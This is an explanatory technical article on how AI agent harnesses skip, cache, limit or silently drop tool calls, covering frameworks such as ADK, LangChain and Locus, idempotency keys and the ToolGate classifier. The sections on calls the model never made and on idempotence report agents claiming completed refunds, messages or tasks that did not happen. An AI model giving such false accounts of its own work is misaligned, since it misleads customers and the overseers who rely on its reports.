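# Skipping Tool Calls in AI Agents: How Executors Decide, and What Happens When an Action Is Silently Dropped

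## What happens to a tool call between the model and the tool

An AI agent is a large language model that uses software tools, such as a web search, a database query or a payment service. The model produces only text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. A separate program, the *executor*, receives the request and either runs it or skips it. The executor is part of the *harness*, all the software around the model that lets it work as an agent.

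In the standard design, the executor runs every valid call. Some executors skip calls to save time and money. *ToolCaching* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts a web search at 700 to 2,000 milliseconds and about $5 per thousand calls, and found that over 40% of the calls in a movie-recommendation dataset were repeats. A *skip* is a decision by the executor not to run a call that the model has made or planned. A *false skip* is a skip of a call that the task needed. A *silent drop* is an action that did not happen, with no notice to the party relying on it.

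### The agent loop

Two developer guides, Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling*, describe essentially the same loop:

1. The harness sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, with a schema for the arguments that each tool takes.
2. The model replies with text, tool calls or both. Each call carries an identifier, the tool's name and the arguments.
3. The executor parses the reply to find the calls, checks them, and runs the ones that pass.
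4. The harness labels each result with the identifier of its call and sends it to the model, along with the conversation so far.
5. The model writes more calls or a final answer. The loop ends when there are no more calls, or when the harness reaches a limit.

The harness checks each call before running it, so a rejected call changes nothing in the outside world. In *From Prompt to Harness*, Mengfan Li (2026) describes a small programming agent whose model makes two calls in one reply, the first to a tool that does not exist. The harness rejects the first call, runs the second, and returns a separate note on each to the model in the original order.

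The model learns what happened only in step 4. According to Anthropic's guide, the model "never runs anything on its own"; it receives the schema and the returned result, but not the code in between. Whoever writes the executor chooses the wording of the result. OpenAI leaves the format open (JSON, error codes, plain text), and Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* allows a result with no content. Nothing in this arrangement requires the returned text to match what happened. If an executor returns "refund issued" without contacting the payment service, the model receives the same text as it would after a real refund.

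The developer does not always control the executor either. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the developer usually receives the reply after those calls have run.

### Six ways a call can end

The last column below refers to the *trace*, the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results.

| Outcome | The model sees | The user can see | A later reader of the trace can see |
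|---|---|---|---|
| Run | The tool's result | The agent's account, and sometimes the effect itself | The call and its result |
| Run, with an error | An error message | Whatever the agent passes on | The call and the error, but not always whether the action took effect |
| Answered from a cache | An earlier result, often unmarked | Nothing unusual | An ordinary-looking result, unless the harness logs cache hits |
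| Refused with a reason | A notice that the call did not run | Whatever the agent passes on | The call and the refusal |
| Answered with an invented value | Something that looks like a result | Nothing unusual, until the missing work matters | An ordinary-looking result, which only outside records can contradict |
| Dropped with no reply | Nothing | Nothing, until the missing work matters | A call without a result, or no call at all |

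Even the first row is less reliable than it looks, because an action can fail to happen even when the executor runs the call. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RECEIPT*, distinguish what the process does from what the harness records and what the agent reports. They collected 158 command-line invocations that ask a question before acting, and ran them with nobody there to answer. When the harness closed the program's input, 18 of 156 invocations (11.5%) returned a success code without doing what the command asked. The file-deletion command `rm -i`, for example, left the files in place. The team chose these commands because they ask questions, so the figure is not an estimate for commands in general. But 7 of the 8 harnesses they tested do close the input when no terminal is attached.

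A tool call can also time out after its action has gone through, and the timeout alone doesn't tell the model whether it did. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Jiapeng Li (2026) built a sandbox of simulated services and compared pairs of cases that differed only in whether the timed-out action had taken effect. The agents' first move after the timeout was the same in 87% of pairs. This was no lower than the 82% agreement between two runs of an identical case, so the agents evidently could not tell whether the action had taken effect.

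A *substituted result* is a value that the executor returns in place of a real tool result. It can be cached from an earlier call, in which case it may be out of date, or it can be invented, such as a bare "ok", an empty string, or a small model's guess. Unless the harness marks substituted results, both kinds look to the model like fresh results from the tool.

A refusal is much easier to work with because the model receives a *skip message*, which is text saying that the call did not run. The model can then try another approach or tell the user. For example, Anthropic's search tool returns the error code `max_uses_exceeded` when an agent has used up its allowance of web searches.

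It is hard to drop a call deliberately without sending any reply. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use*, the company's API rejects the next request if any recorded tool call lacks a result. An executor that returns no result therefore stalls the conversation until something supplies one. CloudWeGo, an open-source software project, offers a component that does this. In its example, a user interrupts an agent that has asked for both the weather and a location, and the component adds a note that the location call "was canceled", which turns the drop into a refusal. The same repair could just as easily insert an empty result. A call can vanish without any reply only if the harness never recognises it as a call.

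### Four reasons for not running a call

The outcomes above describe what comes back after a tool call. They don't explain why a call did not run, and the evidence for the possible reasons varies widely.

- **Predicted to be useless.** A *gate*, meaning a rule or small model that decides call by call whether to execute or skip, estimates that the result will not matter. Learned gates such as ToolGate work this way. The evidence is a forecast, made before anyone has seen the result.
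- **Already answered.** The executor finds the same request among earlier ones and reuses the result. Here the evidence is an actual answer, and the danger is that it has gone stale. Zhai and colleagues suggest keeping real-time data for 60 seconds, computed results for 300 and static knowledge for an hour. The savings can be large: in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), a ten-minute cache removed 35.2% of redundant search calls from the production traces of a question-answering agent, and 27 hours of accumulated waiting with them.
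- **Over a limit.** A counter has run out. This says nothing about the value of the call, and the search that exceeds the budget may be the one that would have found the answer. Limits can at least be recoverable. When Anthropic's server-side loop reaches its cap, it returns a marker meaning that the work is incomplete, and the developer can resume from there.
- **Lost by accident.** Nobody decides anything. Red Hat, the enterprise software company, describes parsers that expect one model's way of formatting calls and miss another's entirely, and parsers that take the first call in a reply and discard the rest. An agent that asked for three things gets one back. Swapping in a cheaper model, or a small update to the existing one, can start this in a system that worked the day before, with no obvious error in the logs.

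*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes pre-execution checks that include permission blocks. These differ from skips because they stop a call that the agent is not allowed to make.

Strictly speaking, only the first three reasons produce skips, because a skip is a decision. The fourth, accident, can still cause a silent drop, and it is the hardest to audit because there is no rule to inspect and no log entry recording that a rule fired.

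### Calls the model never made

Sometimes an action is missing because the model never asked for it. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 recorded runs of simulated customer-service tasks. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent ended by saying it had completed an action that never occurred. One airline agent told a customer that a $686 refund had gone to her card, but the database had no record of it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports agents similarly claiming to have sent a message or uploaded a file when the run contained no such call.

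To the customer, this looks exactly like a refund that the executor skipped, but the repair is different. The fault here is in the model, whereas a skipped refund is a fault in the harness that a better model will not fix.

The trace usually shows whether a call was skipped or never made, because a skipped call appears there with some kind of reply attached. But if the harness saves only the calls it managed to parse, a call lost to a parsing failure will look like one the model never wrote, so an investigator also needs the model's raw output. Mengfan Li recommends treating the proposed call, the action in the environment, the returned observation and the saved record as separate stages, each with its own evidence. When an action's status is uncertain, the harness should report it as uncertain rather than assume success.

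Some designs add *receipts*, signed records that the model cannot forge. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the runtime issues exactly one receipt per tool call, so a call that the agent claims but never made has no receipt. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) makes a distinction that matters more for skipping. Its receipts mark a call rejected before it ran with `executed=false`, and one that ran and failed with `executed=true, ok=false`. Many ordinary traces record both as "error". A receipt can still only record what its issuer can observe, so the `rm -i` command that deleted nothing would probably get a receipt showing success, since it ran and returned the code for success.

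### Reads, side effects and idempotence

A *side effect* is a change a call makes to the outside world, such as a payment, a sent message or a saved record. A *read* fetches information and has no side effects.

A read is useful only for its result, so an executor loses nothing by skipping the call if it already has that result and the result is still current. A payment call is meant to move money, and its result only confirms that the money moved. If the executor skips the call and gives the model an identical confirmation, the payment still hasn't been made.

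A tool's name is a poor guide to whether a call requests information or issues a command. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a messaging tool that can either read the latest message or send "Hello" to Mike. Their system uses a language model to label each request as information or command, and never caches commands. The labelling, which also covers features such as how long a result stays fresh, was nearly 90% accurate. That is good enough for saving money on searches but riskier for messages, because if the model mislabels a command as information, the system could return an old confirmation instead of sending a second, intended message.

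The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool carry hints that it is read-only, destructive or idempotent. A tool without hints counts as a possibly destructive write that is unsafe to repeat. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, so the standard requires harnesses to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server.

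A call is *idempotent* if making it twice has the same effect as making it once. Setting a customer's address is idempotent, but sending an email is not, because the customer gets two. A service can make such an operation idempotent by using an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the client attaches to a request. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the payment company saves its response to the first request with a given key and returns it for every later request with that key, even if it was an error. In effect, Stripe skips the repeated call itself, and it is better placed than the agent's executor to know whether the first request arrived.

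The construction of the key matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it as

key = hash(agent, action type, payload, time bucket).

Two identical payments that a customer intended to make would merge into one if they fell within the same time bucket. A retry that fell in the next bucket would get a new key and could repeat the payment.

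Without idempotency keys, an executor cannot always know whether a repeated call is redundant. Suppose a payment request times out. The request may never have run, or it may still be in transit and go through ten minutes later. Until it does, the payment records show nothing in either case. An executor that allows the retry may therefore charge twice, while one that skips it may leave the payment unmade. Jiapeng Li proves that no policy based on checking alone can rule out both errors unless it knows an upper limit on the delay.

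In the experiments, when an action had completed but its call timed out, leading models duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases because they checked before retrying. When the request was still in transit, they duplicated it in 56%. Offering idempotency keys on every write cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

Idempotence makes it safe to repeat a tool call, but it is not a reason to skip the first one.

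### An invented example: the refund agent

In an invented example, a customer writes to a shop's support agent that her headphones arrived broken and asks for her $80 back. The agent plans to look up the order, check the refund policy, issue the refund and email the customer. She actually paid $60 after a discount. The order is 12 days old, and the shop gives refunds within 30 days.

Suppose the executor skips the order lookup. This is a good decision if the order details are already in the conversation from a minute ago. If they aren't, a message saying the lookup was skipped lets the model request it again or stop. If the executor returns an empty result instead, the model may rely on the customer's own figure and refund $80 for a $60 purchase.

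Skipping the policy check makes no difference to this customer, because her order is within the 30 days. The refund and the email are correct, and the shop's database ends up in the same state as if the check had run. But the check may be a *required call*, one that a policy or procedure requires whether or not its result changes the answer. A gate that learns from past outcomes could easily learn to skip the check to save money, since most customers who ask are entitled to a refund. If someone then asks on day 41, the shop pays a refund it did not owe. In both cases, only the trace shows that the check was missing.

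If the executor skips the refund itself, the customer doesn't get her $60. With a skip message, the model can tell her there has been a delay, or pass the case to a person. With an invented "ok", the model has no evidence of the skip, so it emails her that the money is on its way. Someone reading the trace later finds a call and a normal-looking result, and would have to check the payment service's records to see the problem. The customer finds out if she checks her bank statement. The shop can still issue the full refund then, though it will be late.

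If the email is skipped, the customer has her money but does not know it. She may well write again, and a new conversation may start with a new plan to refund her. Whether she is then paid twice depends on whether the shop's refund call is idempotent. The email is still the easiest of the four calls to dismiss, because it comes last and its result contains nothing the model needs. A test of whether a call's result changes the agent's answer would score the email near zero, and it would score the refund badly for the same reason.

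## How agent frameworks skip a call and what they tell the model

In the refund example, much of the harm came from what the executor sent back in place of the missing result. Developers often get that part of the executor from an *agent framework*, a software library that supplies the agent loop and lets them attach rules to it. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), LangChain and Oracle's Locus each document a way to keep a tool call from running. In place of the call's result, ADK sends the model whatever value the developer's code returns, LangChain's call limiter sends a notice that a limit has been reached, and Locus sends the result of an earlier, identical call.

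### Google's ADK: the developer's value becomes the result

A *callback* is a function that the developer writes and the framework runs at a fixed point in the loop. ADK runs `before_tool_callback` after the model writes a tool call and just before the tool runs. According to ADK's *Types of Callbacks*, the tool runs if the callback returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing". If the callback returns a dictionary (a set of named values), ADK skips the tool and passes the dictionary to the model as the tool's result.

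Google recommends the callback for authorisation checks and caching, among other uses. A refusal, a cached answer and an invented answer all reach the model in the same form, and ADK adds no label, so the model can distinguish them only by the text the developer chose. In one sample, the callback runs before a tool that looks up capital cities. When the model calls the tool to find the capital of "BLOCK", the callback returns "Tool execution was blocked by before_tool_callback", which is a good skip message.

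Google Cloud's documentation for the same callback has a sample that returns `{"result": "ok"}` instead. The comments recommend this technique both for applying policies and for supplying mock data in tests. A fake "ok" is harmless in a test, but with a working shop's refund tool, the model would receive "ok" for a refund that was never made, as in the refund example.

Developers can also skip a call by mistake. ADK runs the tool only if the callback returns `None`. If the callback returns `{}`, ADK skips the tool and gives the model `{}`, which is easy to mistake for a search that found nothing. Returning `{}` can look like a way to let the call proceed because Python treats an empty dictionary as false in most tests.

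The Go version of the capital-city sample may contain a similar mistake. When the model calls the tool for Canada, the callback changes the country to France and returns the changed arguments, with the comment "Proceed with modified args". But the same sample also returns a set of named values to skip a tool. If Go follows the same rule as Python and Java, the lookup never runs, and the model receives `{"country": "France"}` instead of a capital city.

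### Why a log can miss every skip

In Python, a developer can give ADK a list of callbacks, which ADK runs in order until one returns a non-empty value. This is convenient for combining rules, but it can leave gaps in a log because any logging callback later in the list does not run.

With the list `[skip_duplicates, log_call]`, `skip_duplicates` returns `None` for an ordinary call, then `log_call` writes an entry and the tool runs. For a repeated call, `skip_duplicates` returns the earlier result and ADK stops there, so `log_call` never runs. The log therefore omits the calls that `skip_duplicates` stopped, and an engineer who reads it to find out how often the agent skips duplicates will conclude that it never does.

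Putting the logger first only partly solves the problem, because it writes its entry before the next callback decides whether to block the call. The log would contain "calling issue_refund" even if that callback blocked the refund. It is safer for the callback that skips a call to log the skip and the reason. A logger in `after_tool_callback` may miss skipped calls, since ADK documents that callback as running after a tool completes successfully.

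Callback order also matters when a callback returns an empty dictionary. An empty dictionary does not stop the remaining callbacks from running, and ADK acts on the last value that any callback produced. Suppose `skip_duplicates` returns `{}`, and then `log_call`, which only writes to a file, returns `None`. By that rule the last value is `None`, so the tool runs, even if that repeats a payment. If someone later removes `log_call`, the last value becomes `{}` and ADK starts skipping duplicate calls.

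ADK also has *plugins*, which apply callbacks to every agent in an application. Developers register a plugin once, on the component that runs the agents. Plugins run before the callbacks of individual agents. In the TypeScript version, according to the ADK reference, a plugin that returns a value stops the remaining plugins from running. A logging plugin registered first would record every proposed call, but a caching plugin registered ahead of it would keep its cache hits out of the log, just as `skip_duplicates` did.

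Frameworks can reduce the confusion by giving different decisions different names in the code. In rs-adk, a community Rust library, a callback can tell the framework to continue, skip the call and use a substitute value, or deny the call with a reason. The developer has to decide whether a blocked refund is a skip or a denial, and the harness can record the two separately. In Google's Python version, the callback returns a dictionary in both cases.

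### LangChain: a limit and a notice

LangChain's `ToolCallLimitMiddleware` counts tool calls and stops them once a limit runs out. (*Middleware* is code that a framework runs around the steps of the agent loop.) The developer can limit one named tool or all tools together. The guide from LangChain describes two counters:

- A *run limit* covers the work on one user message, and starts again from zero with the next message.
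- A *thread limit* covers the whole conversation. It needs a *checkpointer*, a component that saves the agent's state between messages.

For example, if the run limit is three searches and the thread limit is ten, an agent could make three searches for each of the first three messages but only one for the fourth.

The developer also chooses what happens when a call exceeds the limit. Under `continue`, the default, LangChain blocks the call, sends the model an error message and lets the agent carry on. Under `error`, it raises an exception, which stops the agent and leaves the surrounding program to handle it. Under `end`, it stops the agent and writes a closing message to the user.

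During 2026, LangChain changed how `end` handles other pending calls. Models often request several calls in one reply, and some of these may be within the limit. In February, LangChain warned on its reference page that `end` would raise a "not implemented" error if other calls were pending. By May, it had updated the page to say that each of the other pending calls gets a message explaining that LangChain skipped it.

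An older LangChain test, hosted on the code-analysis service Supermodel, shows why this mattered. In *test_parallel_tool_calls_with_limit_end_mode()*, a model requests three searches at once under a limit of one. The first search is within the limit, but `end` stops the agent before any tool runs. The two blocked searches get error messages, and the first gets no reply. A companion test covers the same request under `continue`.

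| Setting | Searches that run | What the model receives | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| `continue` | The first | One result and two error messages | Whatever the agent passes on |
| `error` | None | Nothing | Whatever the surrounding program passes on |
| `end`, older version | None | Two error messages, and no reply to the first search | A message about the limit |
| `end`, newer version | None | Two error messages, and a note that LangChain skipped the first search | A message about the limit |

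The "not implemented" error appeared when the pending calls belonged to different tools. According to a test in Supermodel, the reason was that LangChain would be stopping the agent while other tools should still run. The newer version stops anyway and records what it skipped. That is better than leaving a call unanswered, but it makes the failure easier to miss. Suppose only web searches are limited, and a support agent requests one search too many and an email to the customer in the same reply. The older version would have raised an error, which the developer would probably have noticed. The newer one ends the run normally and skips the email because the search limit was reached.

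The model gets a message about the email, but the run is over, so it can't act on the message until the user writes again. The user may not hear about the email. In the copy of the code from Supermodel, the closing message gives only the limit and the count, something like "'search' tool call limit reached: run limit exceeded (4/3 calls)". If the newer version keeps that wording, the email is silently dropped from the user's point of view, even though the conversation history records it correctly.

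LangChain's guide and version 1.4.0 of its JavaScript package still describe the older behaviour, so developers need to check which version they have.

The wording of an error message can discourage a model from making later calls that are allowed. Supermodel's *_build_tool_message_content()* contains the text that the model receives, "Tool call limit exceeded. Do not call 'search' again." The programmers left out any mention of runs and threads because the model has no concept of either. The model therefore gets the same instruction whether the limit lasts for the whole conversation or only until the next message. The text stays in the conversation, so even after the limit resets, a model that follows it literally may refuse to search for the user's next question. The trace would then show no skipped call, because the model never made one.

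The message text is also the only reliable sign that a blocked call did not run. LangChain gives these messages the status "error", but its separate tool-error component gives the same status to a tool that ran and failed, so a program that counts errors by status would mix the two. This matters little for a search. After a failed payment, however, somebody has to check whether the money moved, which is unnecessary if LangChain blocked the payment.

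### Repairing a call that never got a result

A tool call without a reply, like the first search in the older `end` test, can cause an API error when the conversation resumes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs both require a tool message for each recorded call, and LangChain's *INVALID TOOL RESULTS* reproduces OpenAI's error. In CloudWeGo's agent framework Eino, the PatchToolCalls component scans the conversation before each request to the model and inserts a placeholder for each call without a result.

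CloudWeGo's *PatchToolCalls* lists three common causes of missing tool results. The user may send a new message before a tool has finished or cancel a call awaiting approval, or the harness may lose some results when it restores a saved session. The default placeholder covers only the first cause. It tells the model that the call "was canceled" because another message came in before it could finish.

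That explanation can be false if the result was lost. Suppose the refund agent pays the customer $60, but the server restarts before the harness saves the result. When the session resumes, PatchToolCalls finds a refund call without a reply and inserts the standard text. The model reads that the refund never finished, so it issues the refund again. The customer gets $120 in total unless the payment service detects the repeat.

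Even if the user interrupts a call, the request may already have reached the payment service. CloudWeGo lets developers supply their own placeholder text, but the function that generates it receives only the tool's name, the call's identifier and a general context object. The function can't determine whether the call ran unless the developer connects it to other records. In its example of custom text, CloudWeGo writes that the call "was skipped", which is just as much of a guess. A more accurate placeholder would be "No result was recorded. The call may or may not have run." For a payment, the text could also include an instruction to check the records before trying again.

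The guess can also persist, because Eino keeps the placeholder in the agent's saved state. CloudWeGo recommends running PatchToolCalls before any component that summarises the conversation. A later summary may well present it as fact that a refund was cancelled, without including the original call and placeholder that would let a reader question it.

### Oracle's Locus: the receipt from the first call

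Oracle designed the deduplication in Locus for tools with side effects, such as bookings, charges and emails. The developer marks a tool with `idempotent=True`. The label is slightly misleading, since charging a card is not idempotent. The mark tells Locus to make repeated calls behave as if it were. Oracle's *Idempotency* describes how this works:

1. The model writes a call to a marked tool.
2. Locus puts the arguments into a standard form, so that spacing and the order of the fields make no difference. It then computes a *hash*, a short code that comes out the same whenever the tool's name and arguments are the same.
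3. Locus looks for that hash among the calls it has already recorded in the current run.
4. If there is no match, the tool runs and Locus records the result. If there is a match, Locus returns the recorded result without running the tool.

The main example in Oracle's *Tool execution* is a flight booking. The model books flight AA-181 in the second iteration of the agent loop, and the tool charges the customer and returns a receipt. In the fifth iteration the model writes the same call again, perhaps because the receipt was ambiguous or a network fault made the booking look like a failure. Locus finds the match before it starts any tool and returns the receipt from the second iteration, so the customer pays only once.

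Skipping the second call makes sense because Locus has a record that an identical call already ran. The model cannot tell that the call was skipped, but that does no harm here because the flight is booked either way.

Oracle promises that the customer "gets billed once. Always," but the protection has documented limits. The record of calls lasts for one run unless a checkpointer restores it, and two agents that make the same call will each charge the customer. Duplicate calls within a single reply may also get through. Locus checks the calls in a reply against those it has already recorded, then by default runs them at the same time. If that is the only check, two identical bookings in one reply would both run, because neither would match a recorded call.

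Skipping a repeated call causes more trouble when the first call failed. Locus records the error as that call's result, so an identical retry gets the same error without reaching the tool. Oracle says the model must change an argument to try again. But `book_flight` takes only a flight and a customer, and the model cannot change either without booking the wrong flight or charging the wrong person. A ten-second outage at the billing service could therefore prevent the booking for the rest of the run. Each retry returns the old error, which looks to the model like new evidence that the service is still down.

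After a timeout, an executor may have to risk either a double charge or a missed one. Locus risks the missed charge, which is defensible because that is often the smaller harm for a payment. But it should at least tell the model that it did not send the retry.

Small changes in wording cause the opposite error. Another of Oracle's examples is `email_cfo`, which sends a finance chief a summary of a purchase order. Oracle says the email arrives only once, however often the agent repeats the call. But the summary is one of the hashed arguments, and a model that rewrites it may well change a word. The hash then differs, and the finance chief gets a second email.

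### Two identical calls that should both run

Locus treats the same name and arguments as the same request. That assumption fails for two ordinary kinds of call.

Suppose an agent starts a long data export and then calls `get_job_status(job_id="42")` every few minutes, always with the same arguments. If the developer has marked the tool as idempotent, the first check executes and returns "running". Every later check in that run also returns "running", even after the export has finished. The agent waits until it reaches some other limit, or tells the user that the export is stuck. The replies contain no sign of the problem, because a slow job would return the same status.

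Oracle advises against marking read-only tools, and the order-status example in its *Tools* is unmarked. But the reason it gives is that repeated reads use few resources, and its troubleshooting table calls a marked lookup "harmless but wasteful". That description is fair for a lookup whose answer never changes, but wrong for a status check, which is repeated to find out whether the answer has changed.

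The other case is a repeated purchase that the customer wants. Suppose she asks for two seats on flight AA-181, both on her account. The booking tool has no field for the number of seats, so the model books one seat and then makes an identical call for the other. Locus returns the first receipt again. With two receipts for two requests, the model tells her that both seats are booked, but she has only one. The model might notice that both receipts carry the same booking reference. Otherwise, she may not find out about the mistake until she gets to the airport.

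Oracle does warn developers not to mark a tool that creates something new on every call, such as one that generates unique identifiers. A booking tool should create a new booking on each call when someone wants two, but not when a model repeats a call by mistake, so no single setting on the tool is right for both cases. Oracle says deduplication also guards against users asking again for something already done, but a user who says "book it again" may be doing that or may want another seat.

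The two cases differ in the customer's intention, which the arguments don't contain. An idempotency key can convey it if the caller chooses the key carefully. Xoxoday, whose software runs loyalty programmes, tells its clients to create a new key only for a new transaction. The same approach would work for the flights if the tool required a passenger's name or a seat number on each order. Orders for two seats would then produce different hashes, while an accidental repeat would still match. Letting the model invent a new identifier for every call would not help, because a model that retried an order to make sure it went through would create another identifier and pay again.

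### Skip message or substituted result

Of the three frameworks, only LangChain reliably lets the model tell a skip from a real result, and then only when the agent continues or the conversation resumes. Its notice does not resemble anything a search would return. With ADK, whether the model can tell depends on whether the developer wrote an honest message. With Locus, the model generally cannot tell, because the substituted result is a genuine receipt that the same tool produced for the same arguments. A placeholder from PatchToolCalls shows the model that a result is missing, but the reason it gives is less reliable.

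Executors should not always send a bare skip message. ToolGate, the learned gate, returns a fixed skip message, which makes sense when the executor has no result to offer. But after a repeated booking, a model told only "skipped" would not get the booking reference it may need for its next step. It might also respond by changing an argument and trying again, which in Locus means a second charge. A substituted result gives the model the information the call was meant to return, and for reads the executor can check that the information is still current, as AgentPRO does.

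An executor can send both. For the repeated flight booking, it could return something like this:

`{"executed": false, "reason": "identical to an earlier call", "earlier_result": {...}}`

The model would receive its booking reference and a statement that the latest call booked nothing. If the customer wanted two seats, the model could request help instead of reporting success. ADK already allows this because it passes the model any dictionary the callback returns.

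In Locus, a tool's author can partly address this by including the time in every result, because Locus returns the recorded result unchanged, including the original time. A model given the current time could then detect that the receipt for the second seat predates the request for that seat, or that a job "running as of 14:02" was last checked an hour ago.

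## ToolGate: skipping calls predicted not to change the answer

LangChain's limiter and Locus both rely on earlier calls, either by counting them or by matching a new call to one of them. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small classifier to predict, before a tool call runs, whether its result will decide the agent's answer. If the prediction is no, the executor skips the call. In the paper's main tests, the gate removed 63% to 85% of calls and cut the use of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, by about a third. Average accuracy stayed level or rose slightly.

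The agent in these tests answers multiple-choice questions about images. Liu and colleagues built it on the 30-billion- and 235-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a family of vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The agent alternates between written reasoning and calls to six tools: a text reader (OCR), a general object detector, a detector for small objects, a tool that outlines objects, a cropping tool and a depth estimator.

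The questions come from five benchmarks. V\*Bench has 191 questions about fine details. HR-Bench-4k and HR-Bench-8k each have 800 about very large images. MME-RealWorld-Lite has 1,919 about real-world scenes, and CV-Bench has 2,638 about counting and spatial relations.

### What the calls did to the answer

Liu and colleagues first let the 30B agent run every call it made. Just before and just after each call, they asked the agent for its best answer so far, as a single letter. They call this a *forced-answer probe*.

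Of 15,782 calls, 11.8% (about 1,860) corrected a wrong answer, 9.9% (about 1,560) made a correct answer wrong, and the other 78.3% left the answer unchanged. The net gain was about 300 correct answers.

Tools can do much better than that. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026), a smaller Qwen3-VL model first answered the V\*Bench questions from heavily shrunken images, then received a close-up. The close-up corrected 63 wrong answers and made 5 correct ones wrong. That is close to the best a crop could do, because the first view was deliberately poor and the close-up always showed the right region. ToolGate's agent has to choose the tool and where to point it.

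ToolGate's unrestricted 30B agent seems to use its six tools badly, scoring 75.9% on V\*Bench. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives the 30B model 89.5% with tools, and its "thinking" variant, which reasons at length before answering, 81.2% without any. The set-ups differ, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the gate had an unusually large number of useless calls to remove. Some of that waste may be common. Wang, Feng and colleagues report in *AdaTooler-V* that open-source models often call vision tools when a question doesn't need them, which adds computation and lowers performance.

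### How a wrong result overturns a right answer

One explanation for the harmful calls is that the agent trusts a tool's result over its own reading of the image. To test this, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 calls and had a vision-language model judge whether each result was correct. The judge considered 802 results checkable. In 309 of these, the tool was wrong and the agent's answer before the call was right. The agent's answer became wrong in 43 of those 309 cases (13.9%).

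The annotation is noisy: when the team ran the judge twice, its labels differed on 35% of the calls, about whether the result was checkable, whether it was correct, or both. The figure also lacks a baseline. Across all calls, 9.9% broke a right answer, which can only happen when the agent already has one. If about 70% of calls started from a right answer, roughly the agent's final accuracy, then about 14% of those calls broke it, counting both correct and wrong tool results. The sample therefore doesn't show that wrong results do more damage than correct ones.

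Liu and colleagues found clearer evidence in a controlled test. They showed the model images from Visual Genome, a collection with labelled objects, and asked whether an object known to be present was visible. Before the question, they inserted a made-up detector message. The model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.993 when the message reported the object and 0.142 when it reported no such object. Instructing the model to distrust results that contradict the image raised the lower figure only to 0.461.

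So a false result can make the model answer wrongly when it would otherwise have been right, and a warning only partly helps. Liu and colleagues conclude that keeping a bad result out of the conversation may be more reliable than relying on the agent to discount it. But ToolGate has to decide before the result exists, so although it can learn that a detector is often unhelpful in a certain kind of situation, it can't check whether a particular detection will be wrong.

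### Value of information and its stand-in

The quantity that an ideal gate would use is the *value of information* of a call, which Liu and colleagues define as

value = P(final answer correct | execute) − P(final answer correct | skip).

If the agent would be right 80% of the time after reading a sign with OCR and 65% of the time without it, the call has a value of 0.15. A call that tends to mislead the agent has a negative value. In decision theory, information is worth gathering if its expected benefit outweighs the resources needed to get it. The formula measures only the benefit, so the threshold for making a call has to account for those resources.

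A log of past runs is not enough to calculate this number because each run contains only one of the two continuations. If the agent ran OCR and answered correctly, the log does not show what the agent would have answered without OCR.

Researchers can get the missing half by experiment. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes copying the state of the environment at each decision, trying every permitted action from that point, and letting the agent continue. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) defines a call's usefulness as how much it changes the chance of success, which researchers can estimate by running the agent repeatedly from before and after the call. Either method would have suited ToolGate, whose tools change nothing in the outside world, but would have required rerunning the agent from thousands of recorded calls.

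Liu and colleagues approximated the value of information with a *proxy label* that is easier to compute. It marks a call as worth executing only if the answer was wrong before the call and correct both after it and at the end of the run.

| Answer before the call | Answer after the call | Final answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Execute |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Skip |
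| Right | Right | Right or wrong | Skip |
| Right | Wrong | Right or wrong | Skip |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right or wrong | Skip |

Harmful calls and calls that merely repeat what the agent knows get the same "skip" label. A call also gets this label if it leaves the answer wrong for now but supplies something a later step needs.

The label can also err in the other direction, by crediting a tool with an answer that the agent might have got right with more reasoning alone. The probe before a call requires an immediate answer, whereas an agent whose call the executor skips can keep reasoning or try another tool. *TACO* (2026), which uses a similar before-and-after comparison to train a model, notes that the difference includes the effect of the extra reasoning that follows the tool's result.

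### One call through the gate

One of the team's published examples asks how many armchairs are in an image. The options are 3, 1, 2 and 0.

1. The agent has already cropped the image and found an armchair. To check the rest of the image, it writes the call `detect_small_object("armchair")`.
2. ToolGate intercepts the call and assembles a text of up to 1,500 characters. It contains the question and options, shortened versions of the agent's earlier reasoning, calls and results, and the pending call. If the text is too long, ToolGate drops the oldest part of the history.
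3. MiniLM, a small language model, converts the text into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. ToolGate adds nine more: the step number divided by ten, whether this is the first call, whether the agent has used the same tool before, and six that identify the tool.
4. A *logistic regression* multiplies each of the 393 numbers by a learned weight, adds up the products with a constant, and converts the total *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). Here the score is 0.45.
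5. The threshold is 0.5, so the executor skips the call and returns a fixed skip message. The agent answers that there is one armchair.

The gate runs in less than 10 milliseconds on one processor core, far less time than a vision tool takes. It receives no image and no information about the model's confidence, so in this example its only evidence about the armchairs is what the agent has written.

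Without ToolGate, the detector reports two armchairs and the agent answers "2". The call therefore changed the answer, and skipping it either prevented a mistake or caused one. The paper's other two examples, about a clock and some stones, also end in different answers with and without the gate.

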